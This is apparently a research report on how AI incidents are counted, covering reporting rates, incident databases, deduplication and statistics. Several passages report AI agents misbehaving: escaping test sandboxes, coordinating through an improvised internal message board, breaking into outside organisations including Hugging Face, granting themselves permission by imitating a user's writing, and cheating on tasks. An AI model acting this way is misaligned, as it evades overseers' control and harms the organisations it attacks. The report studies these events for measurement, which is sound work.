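The last two together make up the reporting rate. In this invented example, the developer discloses every failure it notices.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
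| True failures per 1,000 runs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| True failures | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Share noticed | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Recorded failures | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded failures per 1,000 runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In year 2 the developer runs twice as many tests, and the number of recorded failures doubles although the model fails at the same rate. Dividing by the number of tests corrects for this. In year 3 the model is half as likely to fail, but the developer now reads every log, and recorded failures double again. This time dividing by the number of tests doesn't help, because the recorded rate doubles while the true rate halves.

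The failure rate depends on how hard the tests are. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, and that in those runs the task could not be solved any other way. Some tests are impossible by mistake. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May needed files it had no permitted way to open, which OpenAI had not intended. A developer who removed all the impossible tasks from a test suite would probably record fewer escape attempts without having changed the model.

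Events at Anthropic show how much the number of known incidents depends on whether anyone looks for them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. If OpenAI's agents had not been caught in July, the number of known incidents at Anthropic might still be zero.

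OpenAI's own total grew in the same way. Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report that investigators were going back through logs from earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had also found close to 30 edits by agents on a chemistry teacher's wiki, and more than 100 messages that agents had exchanged on text-sharing sites. The security specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) thought such escapes were nothing new, and were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to see them as they happened. If they are right, some of the summer's apparent rise in incidents came from people finding more of them.

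Dates in the AI Incident Database (AIID) could strengthen the false impression of a sudden outbreak of incidents. AIID dates one of Anthropic's three incidents to 30 July, the day Anthropic published its findings, but Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July, so the incident must have happened earlier. A monthly chart based on such dates would show when companies disclosed incidents, not when the incidents happened.

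Willingness to disclose also affects comparisons between companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 24 agent incidents drawn from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 occurred in real use, but counts of such incidents depend on what companies disclose, just as counts of test failures do. Because Anthropic supplied most of the material, the list can't show whether its models misbehave more than OpenAI's. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, but it listed only those it considered most interesting.

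### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tries to count similar behaviour in real use. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, collects public posts on the social network X about AI systems that escaped their users' control, lied or ignored instructions. The behaviour alone is enough for a case to be counted, and most cases have not caused significant harm, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). In some cases, agents imitated a user's writing style to grant themselves permission.

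The observatory counts an event only if somebody notices it, considers it significant and posts about it (Eastern Eye, 2026). Most of this year's posts came from software developers who use AI at work. If an agent misled an accountant who isn't on X, the incident would not be counted, and the observatory says its figures probably understate the problem.

The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 93.67% from June, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That implies 158 in June. News of the breach could have caused some of the increase, since developers who had just read about rogue agents may have been quicker to notice and post about odd behaviour in their own.

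The timing limits how much of the increase publicity can explain. OpenAI's announcement came on 21 July, with eleven days of the month left. If posts had continued at June's rate of about five a day until then, there would have been about 105 by 20 July. The other 201 would have to have appeared in the last eleven days, at about 18 a day, or three and a half times June's rate. Counting from Hugging Face's first disclosure on 16 July, the rate would have to rise 2.7-fold. Social media posts can surge that much, but publicity would need to have a very large effect to account for the whole increase. A daily count would help, because the breach could not have caused a rise that began in the first half of July.

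June may also have been an unusually quiet month, so comparing July with June alone probably exaggerates the rise. The observatory's total was 1,664 in August, and according to press reports, more than 1,600 of those incidents were from 2026. Subtracting June and July leaves 1,200. If all of these were from January to May, those months averaged 240 each, and July was only 28% above that average. If 300 of them were from August, the average for January to May would be 180, still higher than June.

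The observatory's researchers also reported that a growing proportion of cases showed severe deception or conflict with users' intentions. Publicity would be more likely to bring in trivial cases, so this is some evidence of a real change. The evidence is not strong, because people who have just read about a rogue agent may also describe their own experiences more dramatically. The number of posts would also rise if more people used agents for longer tasks, and the observatory's count does not adjust for usage.

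AIM's software then picked up the news coverage. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) combines the observatory's 300-odd incidents for July into one AIM entry.

### Whether to include tests

Including test failures in a public total could penalise the developers who test most. Anthropic found its three incidents because it searched 141,006 runs, and a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. If regulators and journalists held each failure against the company, the simplest way to improve its record would be to run fewer tests, make them easier or stop reading the logs, all of which would make the models more dangerous.

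The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes incident reporting from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It treats preliminary red-teaming findings as information that a developer may voluntarily share with the government, and incident reporting as a formal notification.

The argument for counting failures in testing is that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour before a model reaches the public. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly, which would partly address the worry about penalties. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies and other actors a reason to avoid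 reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file.

The alert of 27 June is a good test of GovAI's recommendation. OpenAI's responders had already worked out that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. A duty to report might have alerted someone who would have stopped the tests. However, widening the rule would probably have helped only with a short deadline. The report would have been due on 12 July under California's 15-day limit, in the middle of the breach, and on 30 June under New York's 72-hour limit, more than a week before the agents reached Hugging Face.

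An authority could collect reports of test failures and publish them separately from its harm total, as it could with near misses. Break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face would still count as harm, because the victim loses the same data whether or not the agent was taking a test.

### Failures per test run

A separate series could show failures as a share of test runs, so that running more tests would not in itself make the results look worse. The figures from 2026 show that much else would have to be standardised first.

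| Tests | What counted as a failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs | Break-in at a real organisation (6 runs) | 0.004% |
| Opus 5.5 in adversarial tests | Attempt to escape from the sandbox | 1.5% |
| AISI's 122 runs with seven models | Any action outside the test's scope (10 runs) | 8% |

AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI counted a much wider range of behaviour. It also gave its agents open access to the internet, as its *Incident Report* explains, whereas most of Anthropic's test environments are offline. The rates don't show that AISI tested models 2,000 times as dangerous, since Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, was also responsible for most of the out-of-scope actions at AISI.

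Totals that combine all models can also mislead. Scientific American reports that 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions at AISI came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference would mean little if Mythos 5 had also accounted for most of the 122 runs. A useful report would give the number of runs for each model and each type of test.

None of these rates can be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Test rates are more useful for comparing a model with its successor, provided the developer repeats the tests under the same conditions and monitors both models equally well.

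A rate also counts all failures equally. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. In another, a newer research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. A developer would want to know about that difference, and a severity scale could record some of it. The Institute for Security and Technology has a severity scale for loss of control, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2.

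The Hugging Face breach is hard to count in a failure rate because the agents worked together across test runs. One reconstruction, which AIID includes among its reports, put the number of agents at 700, so the breach could count as one failure or hundreds, depending on the unit. Anthropic avoided this ambiguity for its own tests by publishing both the number of incidents (three) and the number of runs involved (six).

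## When repeated harm counts as one incident or many

Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the chatbot Grok generated and shared about 3 million sexualised images of people who had not consented to them. According to OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), about 23,000 of the images probably showed minors. An editor could count this as one incident, one per victim or one per image. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one entry for the episode, with 28 reports attached, while AIM has at least six entries.

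Neither record counts victims or images, so two entries can differ enormously in scale. *Incident 1511* in the AI Incident Database (AIID) covers X users who asked Grok to reveal redacted women and children in photographs from the Epstein files. The entry is based on 31 requests that the investigative group Bellingcat reviewed. It counts as one incident in AIID's total, as does the entry for 3 million images.

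### Reports, incidents and variants

AIID's editors attach later articles about an event to its existing entry, and Atherton and McGregor tell them to do the same with lawsuits and regulators' responses. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the regulator's notice goes in the original entry.

The rule is harder to apply when the same thing happens to someone else. McGregor and colleagues considered a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that keeps misidentifying people. Treating every case as a separate incident would soon create more work than the editors could handle, so the researchers proposed "variants". A variant is a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. It gets a number under its parent incident, so the second variant of Incident 50 would be 50.2.

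Filing repeated harms as variants of an existing incident saves work, but the incident count then partly measures new kinds of failure. Suppose a system misidentifies one person in its first year and fifty in its second. If the editors file all fifty as variants of the first case, the count is one new incident in the first year and none in the second.

The rule also depends on how much the editors know. Atherton and McGregor usually advise editors who can't identify the system behind one of two similar events to link the events as related incidents instead of calling one a variant. Two scams that use the same voice-cloning tool could therefore count as one incident if the tool is known and two if it isn't, so better information about scammers' tools could lower the count.

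Editors may also open a new incident for a repeated event if listing it as a variant would hide a distinct actor, location or institutional response. AIID has treated similar events differently. It has one entry called "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes", but Paeth and colleagues note that it also has several separate entries for accidents involving the same vehicle models. News reports and investigations often group such crashes without giving editors enough detail to separate them.

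### Campaigns and harms without clear edges

Under Atherton and McGregor's rule, a propaganda campaign and an event within it can both count as incidents. The campaign must be a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective, and the event's entry must be useful in its own right to someone searching the database. The same news report can support both entries.

If a campaign contains three such events, editors could reasonably record one incident, three or four. Recording four counts each event twice, once separately and once as part of the campaign. The guide forbids editors to open an entry for every post or image just to increase the number of records, and it tells them to link the campaign to its component events. A researcher could use those links to remove the double counting, but a yearly total doesn't show whether any occurred.

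It makes sense for an archive to create separate entries when they would help people search. Someone looking for deepfakes of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, will find one more easily in its own entry than in a general entry on Russian disinformation. But the number of entries for a campaign then depends partly on what editors expect people to look for.

Some harms have no obvious unit for counting. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe the choice between counting the whole scandal as one incident and counting one incident for each family. They also could not establish when the authorities began using the algorithm or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. A yearly chart that counted the scandal as a single event in one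 year would not show that families suffered for years.

### AIM's four-day window

AIM gathers articles on an event for only four days, so later coverage can become a separate entry. To catch duplicates, the OECD's software compares each new event's summary with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether any belong together.

The window matters because news about a harm can continue for years. If a man dies in November and his family sues the chatbot's developer in February, AIM may count two incidents, one in each year, while AIID's editors would add the lawsuit to the existing entry.

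The Grok entries suggest that the window isn't the only source of duplicates. The first, OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026), is dated 2 January, and others followed on 3, 5, 7, 21 and 23 January. The time gap could explain the last two, but the first three fall within four days. The software apparently treated different angles on the story as different events. The 5 January entry, OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations* (2026), is partly about the official response, which AIID's rule would not count as a new incident.

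Researchers who remove duplicates also have to choose a time window. *Whose Risks Count?* compares records dated within 45 days of each other if their titles and summaries are similar, and a language model then decides which ones describe the same incident. When unsure, the model must keep the records separate to avoid erasing a real incident, even though this can leave duplicates. This rule is reasonable for a study of individual incidents, but it makes the total more likely to be too high than too low.

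*Scheming in the wild* (2026) used a 60-day window for social media posts about AI systems deceiving their users. It started with 895 reports, grouped those with similar wording, and then merged groups that shared a product, a type of action and enough of their text. If two users complained a month apart that the same chatbot had deleted their data, the method could wrongly count their complaints as one incident. The researchers also checked 14 viral incidents by hand, and they acknowledge that the final count could be slightly too high or too low.

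Duplicate entries don't distort a trend if the number per event stays the same from year to year. That is unlikely for AI, because a subject attracts more follow-up stories as it becomes newsworthy, and each story can become another entry.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm compared AIID and AIM with estimates from usage data. It shows how much the choice of unit matters.

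A language model classified each AIID entry by whether it described a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and estimated the smallest and largest number of harms the entry represented. By default, the model was given only the title, the names of those involved and a description, usually about 500 characters long. For AIM, the researchers filtered for US chatbot and content-generation incidents that involved death, injury or psychological harm, then inspected the matches and removed duplicates and composite stories.

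The table shows their results and rates calculated from them. A conversation is "relevant" if a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and "harmful" if the chatbot also responds badly.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harms that the language model estimated from AIID's entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
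| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| People harmed in AIM's individual cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Harmful conversations, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Relevant conversations, estimated from usage data | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| AIID entries per million relevant conversations | 0.5 | 1 | 2 times |
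| AIID individual cases per million relevant conversations | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

Every raw count rose, by factors ranging from 1.7 to 55,000. After adjustment for exposure, the direction of the change also depends on the unit. Entries per relevant conversation doubled, individual cases per relevant conversation stayed the same, and the harmful share fell.

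The number of individual cases in AIM tripled, and the number of entries per case rose from 8 to about 26, so the two increases contributed about equally to AIM's growth. The rise in entries per case reflects more duplicates and composite stories, not more people harmed.

The individual cases are the easiest to interpret, but there are very few. AIID has only two for 2024 and six for 2025. If the risk of a recorded case had been the same in both years, at least six of the eight would still fall in 2025 about one time in seven. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure requires at least three matches in each year to infer a trend from a database, so AIID falls short. They use the databases as a lower bound on harm and base their conclusion on the usage data.

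The estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 harms is even less reliable. Nearly all of it comes from two composite entries, one about chatbot personas designed to promote harm and one about an OpenAI statement. The second is evidently *Incident 1253* in the AI Incident Database. According to its description, hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. These users may be at risk, so the figure measures exposure, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. The same OpenAI disclosure also provides the exposure figure for the usage estimate, so the study in effect counts it as both harm and exposure.

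An entry count can also hide growth. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and found six entries each for 2022 and 2024. But a language model's estimate of the number of victims rose from six to between 15 and 71, because some of the later entries covered several people. The American Civil Liberties Union's count of documented cases also showed no increase, with two in each year.

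### Testing the usage estimate

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is a share of weekly users, not of conversations. Over a year, someone who has five conversations about suicide in a single week counts once, while someone who has one every week counts 52 times. The usage estimate of 12 million "conversations" in 2025 is therefore a count of weeks in which a user was in crisis, and could represent far fewer people.

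Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. The study's inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, because the rate of bad responses fell by slightly more than enough to offset a sevenfold rise in users. If use grew steadily through 2025, the weekly number peaked at roughly 150,000 in July, just before OpenAI replaced its default model. The yearly total rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, even though the weekly number ended slightly below where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

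These figures are based on the assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If other chatbots instead handled a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still responded badly in 60% of them, the harmful share across all chatbots would be 42%, higher than the study's 33% but well below the 60% of 2024. Even if every relevant conversation on other chatbots had gone badly, the overall share would have been about 56%.

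The direction could reverse if people in crisis were much more likely to use other services. Suppose half of all relevant conversations took place on companion apps and other rivals in both years, and the rate of bad responses on those services rose from 30% to 60%. The overall share would then have risen from 45% to about 47%. No published data rule this out. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, by May 2026.

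The larger uncertainty is how often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary use, because the study's rates come from deliberately difficult test conversations. This doesn't affect the trend if the rate in ordinary use fell by the same proportion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that bad responses about suicide and self-harm became 65% less common in real use after the company's latest changes, which is close to the study's assumed 60% fall, from 20% to 8%.

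The earlier fall from 60% to 20% has weaker support. Mengesha and colleagues had to work partly from charts and relative figures, and they had no data for models before GPT-4o. When OpenAI had clinicians compare answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5, while the study's fall from 60% to 8% implies 87% fewer. If the clinicians' figure is right for ordinary use and all of the improvement came in October, the harmful share for 2025 would be about 49% instead of 33%. Harmful conversations would have more than doubled, to nearly 6 million, even though the average relevant conversation would have become somewhat safer.

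The clinicians' agreement about what counted as a bad answer ranged from 71% to 77% across the mental health topics OpenAI tested. OpenAI warns that its estimates of how many users are in crisis may change substantially as its methods improve. The study applies the 0.15% figure from October 2025 to every month since January 2024, so it can't show whether people in crisis became more or less likely to turn to chatbots.

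### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues' model assigns 58.6% of the weight to a "mitigating" trend, in which exposure rises while harm per unit of exposure falls. The rest goes to an "escalating" trend, in which both rise, and an "unclassifiable" category.

To get these weights, the model treats each of the four yearly totals as uncertain. The researchers assumed a 95% chance that the true number of harmful conversations lay between half and twice their estimate. For relevant conversations, they used a factor of 1.5 instead of two. The model then draws many possible sets of totals and classifies each one.

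With these assumptions, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The first figure is the model's unadjusted probability that the average conversation became safer. The model then penalizes disagreement between the draws by subtracting the 14% from the 82%, dividing the remaining 68% between mitigating and escalating, and assigning everything else to unclassifiable. The 58.6% score is therefore deliberately cautious.

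Both numbers depend on uncertainty factors that the researchers chose by judgement. If the factor for harm were three instead of two, the weight for mitigating would drop to about 39%. The model is too cautious in drawing harm and exposure independently, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of bad responses. If the 0.15% were too high, both totals would be too high by the same proportion, and harm per conversation would not change.

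The evidence favours a fall in harm per conversation at ChatGPT, but we can infer much less from it about the size of that fall or about other chatbots. The method's results are firmer with better data. For self-driving cars, whose operators must report certain crashes to a US regulator, the weight for mitigating was 91%.

### A four-part question

Mengesha and colleagues' remedy for confusion about units is to write a precise question before counting anything. Their format, called SORT, has four parts:

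- **Subject:** who or what is at risk, here conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to harm, here a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count, here a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it
- **Timeframe:** the period, here a calendar year

The subjects, opportunity, risk event and period together form a question such as "Among these subjects with this opportunity, how many risk events happen in this period?" The format resembles one that doctors use to frame questions about treatments. Its main benefit is that the subjects and opportunity define the exposure, while the risk event defines the harm. Anyone who changes the risk event from a bad response to a death can see that the number will change, and perhaps the trend too.

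The format also makes it easier to decide whether to count borderline entries. A safety tester who pretends to be suicidal isn't seeking support, so a strict reading of the question would exclude the three safety tests in AIID. The language model included them because the chatbots' responses met the description of the risk event. A more explicit subject, such as "conversations with people who are not testing the system", would have clearly excluded them.

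A question can be too narrow for the available records. A search for teenagers who died by suicide, for example, would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large number of partial matches as a sign that the question may need revising. Researchers who revise it should apply the new version to both years, or the two counts will not be comparable.

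People can still disagree about which entries match. Four people judged a sample of AIID entries on chatbots, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people averaged 0.68 for full matches. Agreement between the language model and a person was 0.81, but there were too few raters to show that the model was as reliable as a human.

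AIID and AIM also lack the data to answer this better question, which is about conversations, because they mostly contain deaths, lawsuits and news stories. For harms that are too private or widespread for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Here, each company would publish how many relevant conversations it finds and how often its chatbot responds badly, using the same definitions every year.

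## Who and what gets reported

Deaths and lawsuits fill the AI databases partly because both leave a public trail. An event without one can drop out at several points before any editor sees it. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an event has to pass to become an entry:

1. **Detection:** someone can tell that harm has happened.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises the harm as a failure of AI.
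3. **Recording:** someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** a database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition.

The first five determine the reporting rate, and the sixth is the counting rule.

In one of their examples of an event that rarely passes all six filters, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection. If she suspects discrimination, she may blame the bank's staff rather than its software. The bank has the data but no reason to publish it, and no applicant can afford to sue, so journalists never hear of the problem. The bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. By contrast, a shocking answer from an American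 chatbot will probably pass all six filters if it spreads on social media and draws a company statement.

The losses multiply. The pass rates in this table are invented, and each applies to the events that got through the filters above it.

| Filter (invented pass rates) | Injury in a robotaxi crash | Robotaxi near miss | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| Attribution | 95% | 80% | 40% |
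| Recording | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Capture | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Scope | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Entries per 1,000 events | 660 | 29 | 9 |

Each filter removes at most a tenth of the crash injuries, but together they remove a third. If all three kinds of event were equally common, the database would contain more than 70 times as many crash injuries as unfair credit scores, even though most events of both kinds meet its definition.

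Small improvements at each filter also multiply. If all six pass rates rose from 90% to 95%, the number of entries would rise by 38% even if the amount of harm stayed the same. A researcher who checked only one filter would find a slight improvement and might conclude that reporting had hardly changed.

### Submitters, sources and countries

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined AIID in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents. Of the database's 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. They averaged 40 submissions each, but most had submitted only one and a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former AIID editors.

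In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that seven submitter names accounted for 462 of the 657 incidents in AIID as of May 2024, or 70%. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which could be any number of people, and another was AIAAIC, which runs a repository of its own. Four named individuals had submitted almost half of the incidents, and Atherton alone had submitted 23%.

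Which incidents enter AIID therefore depends heavily on what a few people read. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover other languages. Relying on a small, experienced group may help the statistics, because its members may judge events more consistently than newcomers would, and the reporting rate might stay stable if the group and its habits did. But the yearly total can change when one busy contributor starts or stops submitting.

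AIID's sources are mostly in English. In Agarwal and Nene's tally, its most common source was the Guardian, with 143 reports, followed by The Verge and the New York Times, and all of the top eight news sites publish mainly in English. AIID had no field for the country of an incident, but AIAAIC did. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 424 (46.9%) concerned the United States alone. The United Kingdom had 6.5%, China 5.9% and India 2.3%.

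Americans also use AI more than most people, so some of this imbalance may be real. As a rough check, Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. ChatGPT is only one product, and many of AIAAIC's incidents predate it or involve other kinds of AI. Still, the gap between 18% and 47% is wide enough to suggest that American incidents are more likely to be recorded.

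Media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up 21.3% of the incidents AIAAIC recorded and banking and financial services 4.4%, while health care was not among the top seven sectors. These shares don't show whether AI does more harm in entertainment than in health care, because celebrities attract reporters and patients' records are private.

A wider search of the news finds many more events. *Whose Risks Count?* merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents, from which it drew the 1,901 that it could compare with company filings. Only 2,872 of the 9,001 came from AIID or AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 came from AIM. Some of AIM's incidents will be leftover duplicates or events that AIID's editors would reject. But even if only half of them are genuine, the two human-edited databases missed about half of the genuine incidents in the merged set.

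The databases can also influence the news they collect. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 AIID blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale. Such stories may prompt other journalists to look for cases, and some of their articles will become AIID entries.

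### What companies disclose

Companies are often the first to know when an AI system they run has failed, but AIID's editors hear from few of them. The editors began tagging public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found a response for only 5.8% of new incidents. The true share is probably higher, since the editors can tag only the responses they know about.

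Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to publish regular reports, and misleading investors can make them liable. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether AIID's incidents appear in those reports. They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to July 2026 and dropped the ones they could not link to a suitable company:

- 400 involved an organisation they could not identify with enough confidence
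- 398 named no specific organisation, only individuals or generic actors
- 243 involved private companies
- 41 involved companies that were listed abroad or no longer listed

Chincholikar and Chawla's final sample had 307 incidents at 21 companies, more than half of them at Alphabet or Meta. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following twelve months.

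| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row is 0.4% to 3.3%. Of the 278 general warnings, only 84 matched both the technology and the harm. Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had affected their accounts or led to formal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise.

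Chincholikar and Chawla do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one embarrassing chatbot answer is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Their study shows that researchers can't use these filings to check whether AIID's list is complete. It can't show how many failures companies keep private, because all 307 incidents were already public.

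Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 with limited harm. Seven disclosures in total are too few to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often. Chincholikar and Chawla calculate that the disclosure rate for severe incidents would have had to reach about 13% for their test to reliably detect a difference.

*Whose Risks Count?* found a similar share in its larger set of incidents, where companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 (1.7%). The two studies share many incidents and filings, so their results are only partly independent. The paper also used a less demanding test, checking whether a company's filings mentioned the *type* of risk behind each incident, before or after it happened. They did for 67% of incidents in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but for 2% of those involving harm to public information, democratic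 processes or the distribution of power. Such harm is spread thinly across the public, so hardly anyone has grounds to sue, and the company has little to warn its investors about.

*Whose Risks Count?* cites figures showing that the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Most of this sixfold rise probably comes from lawyers adding a paragraph of general warning, so a forecaster who took such warnings as a sign of harm would probably overestimate how much harm had grown.

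### AIID against California's collision reports

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions, and can penalise those that don't. These reports provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists. Abraham and colleagues compared 793 of them with AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from between July 2014 and February 2025.

They give the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025. Those dates span only 74 months, so either the dates or the number must be wrong. The results below use the 85-month figure.

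The two monthly counts rise and fall together only weakly, with a correlation of 0.123 on a scale from −1 to 1. Changes in one series account for about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared is 0.015). With 85 months of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.33, which includes zero, so the data are consistent with no relationship.

Even a perfectly steady news record would have fallen far short of 1, however, because AIID's counts are so small. Suppose the state receives an average of *m* reports a month, with variance *V*, and AIID records a random share *p* of them. The expected correlation is then roughly

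1 / √(1 + (1 − *p*)*m* / (*pV*))

Plausible values here are an average of ten reports a month, a standard deviation of five and a share of 7%, which give an expected correlation of about 0.4. So chance in small numbers could explain much of the gap between 0.123 and 1. The remaining gap, from 0.4 to 0.123, suggests that AIID's share of collisions varied or that many of its entries concern other kinds of event.

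Abraham and colleagues also used software to find the months in which each series shifted to a new average level. They found three shifts in AIID and five in the state's record, but only two occurred in both, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three in the state's record came in April 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing, and in December 2021 and August 2023.

Abraham and colleagues mainly hoped to apply the idea of phases, which comes from epidemic monitoring, to AI. Health officials with unreliable case numbers can sometimes still tell whether an outbreak is growing or has settled down. The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases by comparing its count with the series' average and checking whether the count was rising.

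| Phase | Simplified rule | AIID months, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Low count, rising | 0 |
| Rapid expansion | Higher count, rising | 16 |
| Endemic and unmitigated | High count, not rising | 13 |
| Endemic and mitigated | Middling count, not rising | 26 |
| Rare and mitigated | Low count, not rising | 0 |

AIID and the state's record were in the same phase in 15.3% of the overlapping months, or 13 out of 85. Two unrelated series with the same mix of phases would have matched in 9.7% of months by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

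(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

That is barely better than chance.

AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the state had at least one collision in every month. Those 46 months could never match, so kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40 even if all the others had matched. In the 39 months when AIID did have an incident, the phases agreed 13 times, or 33%, against roughly 21% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still poor but higher than the 0.062 for all 85 months.

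The phase labels also change easily when counts are this low. AIID averaged 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so a month with one incident was above average and could not count as "rare". For 26 months, the label was "mitigated" or "unmitigated" depending on whether the cut-off for a high count was above or below half a standard deviation.

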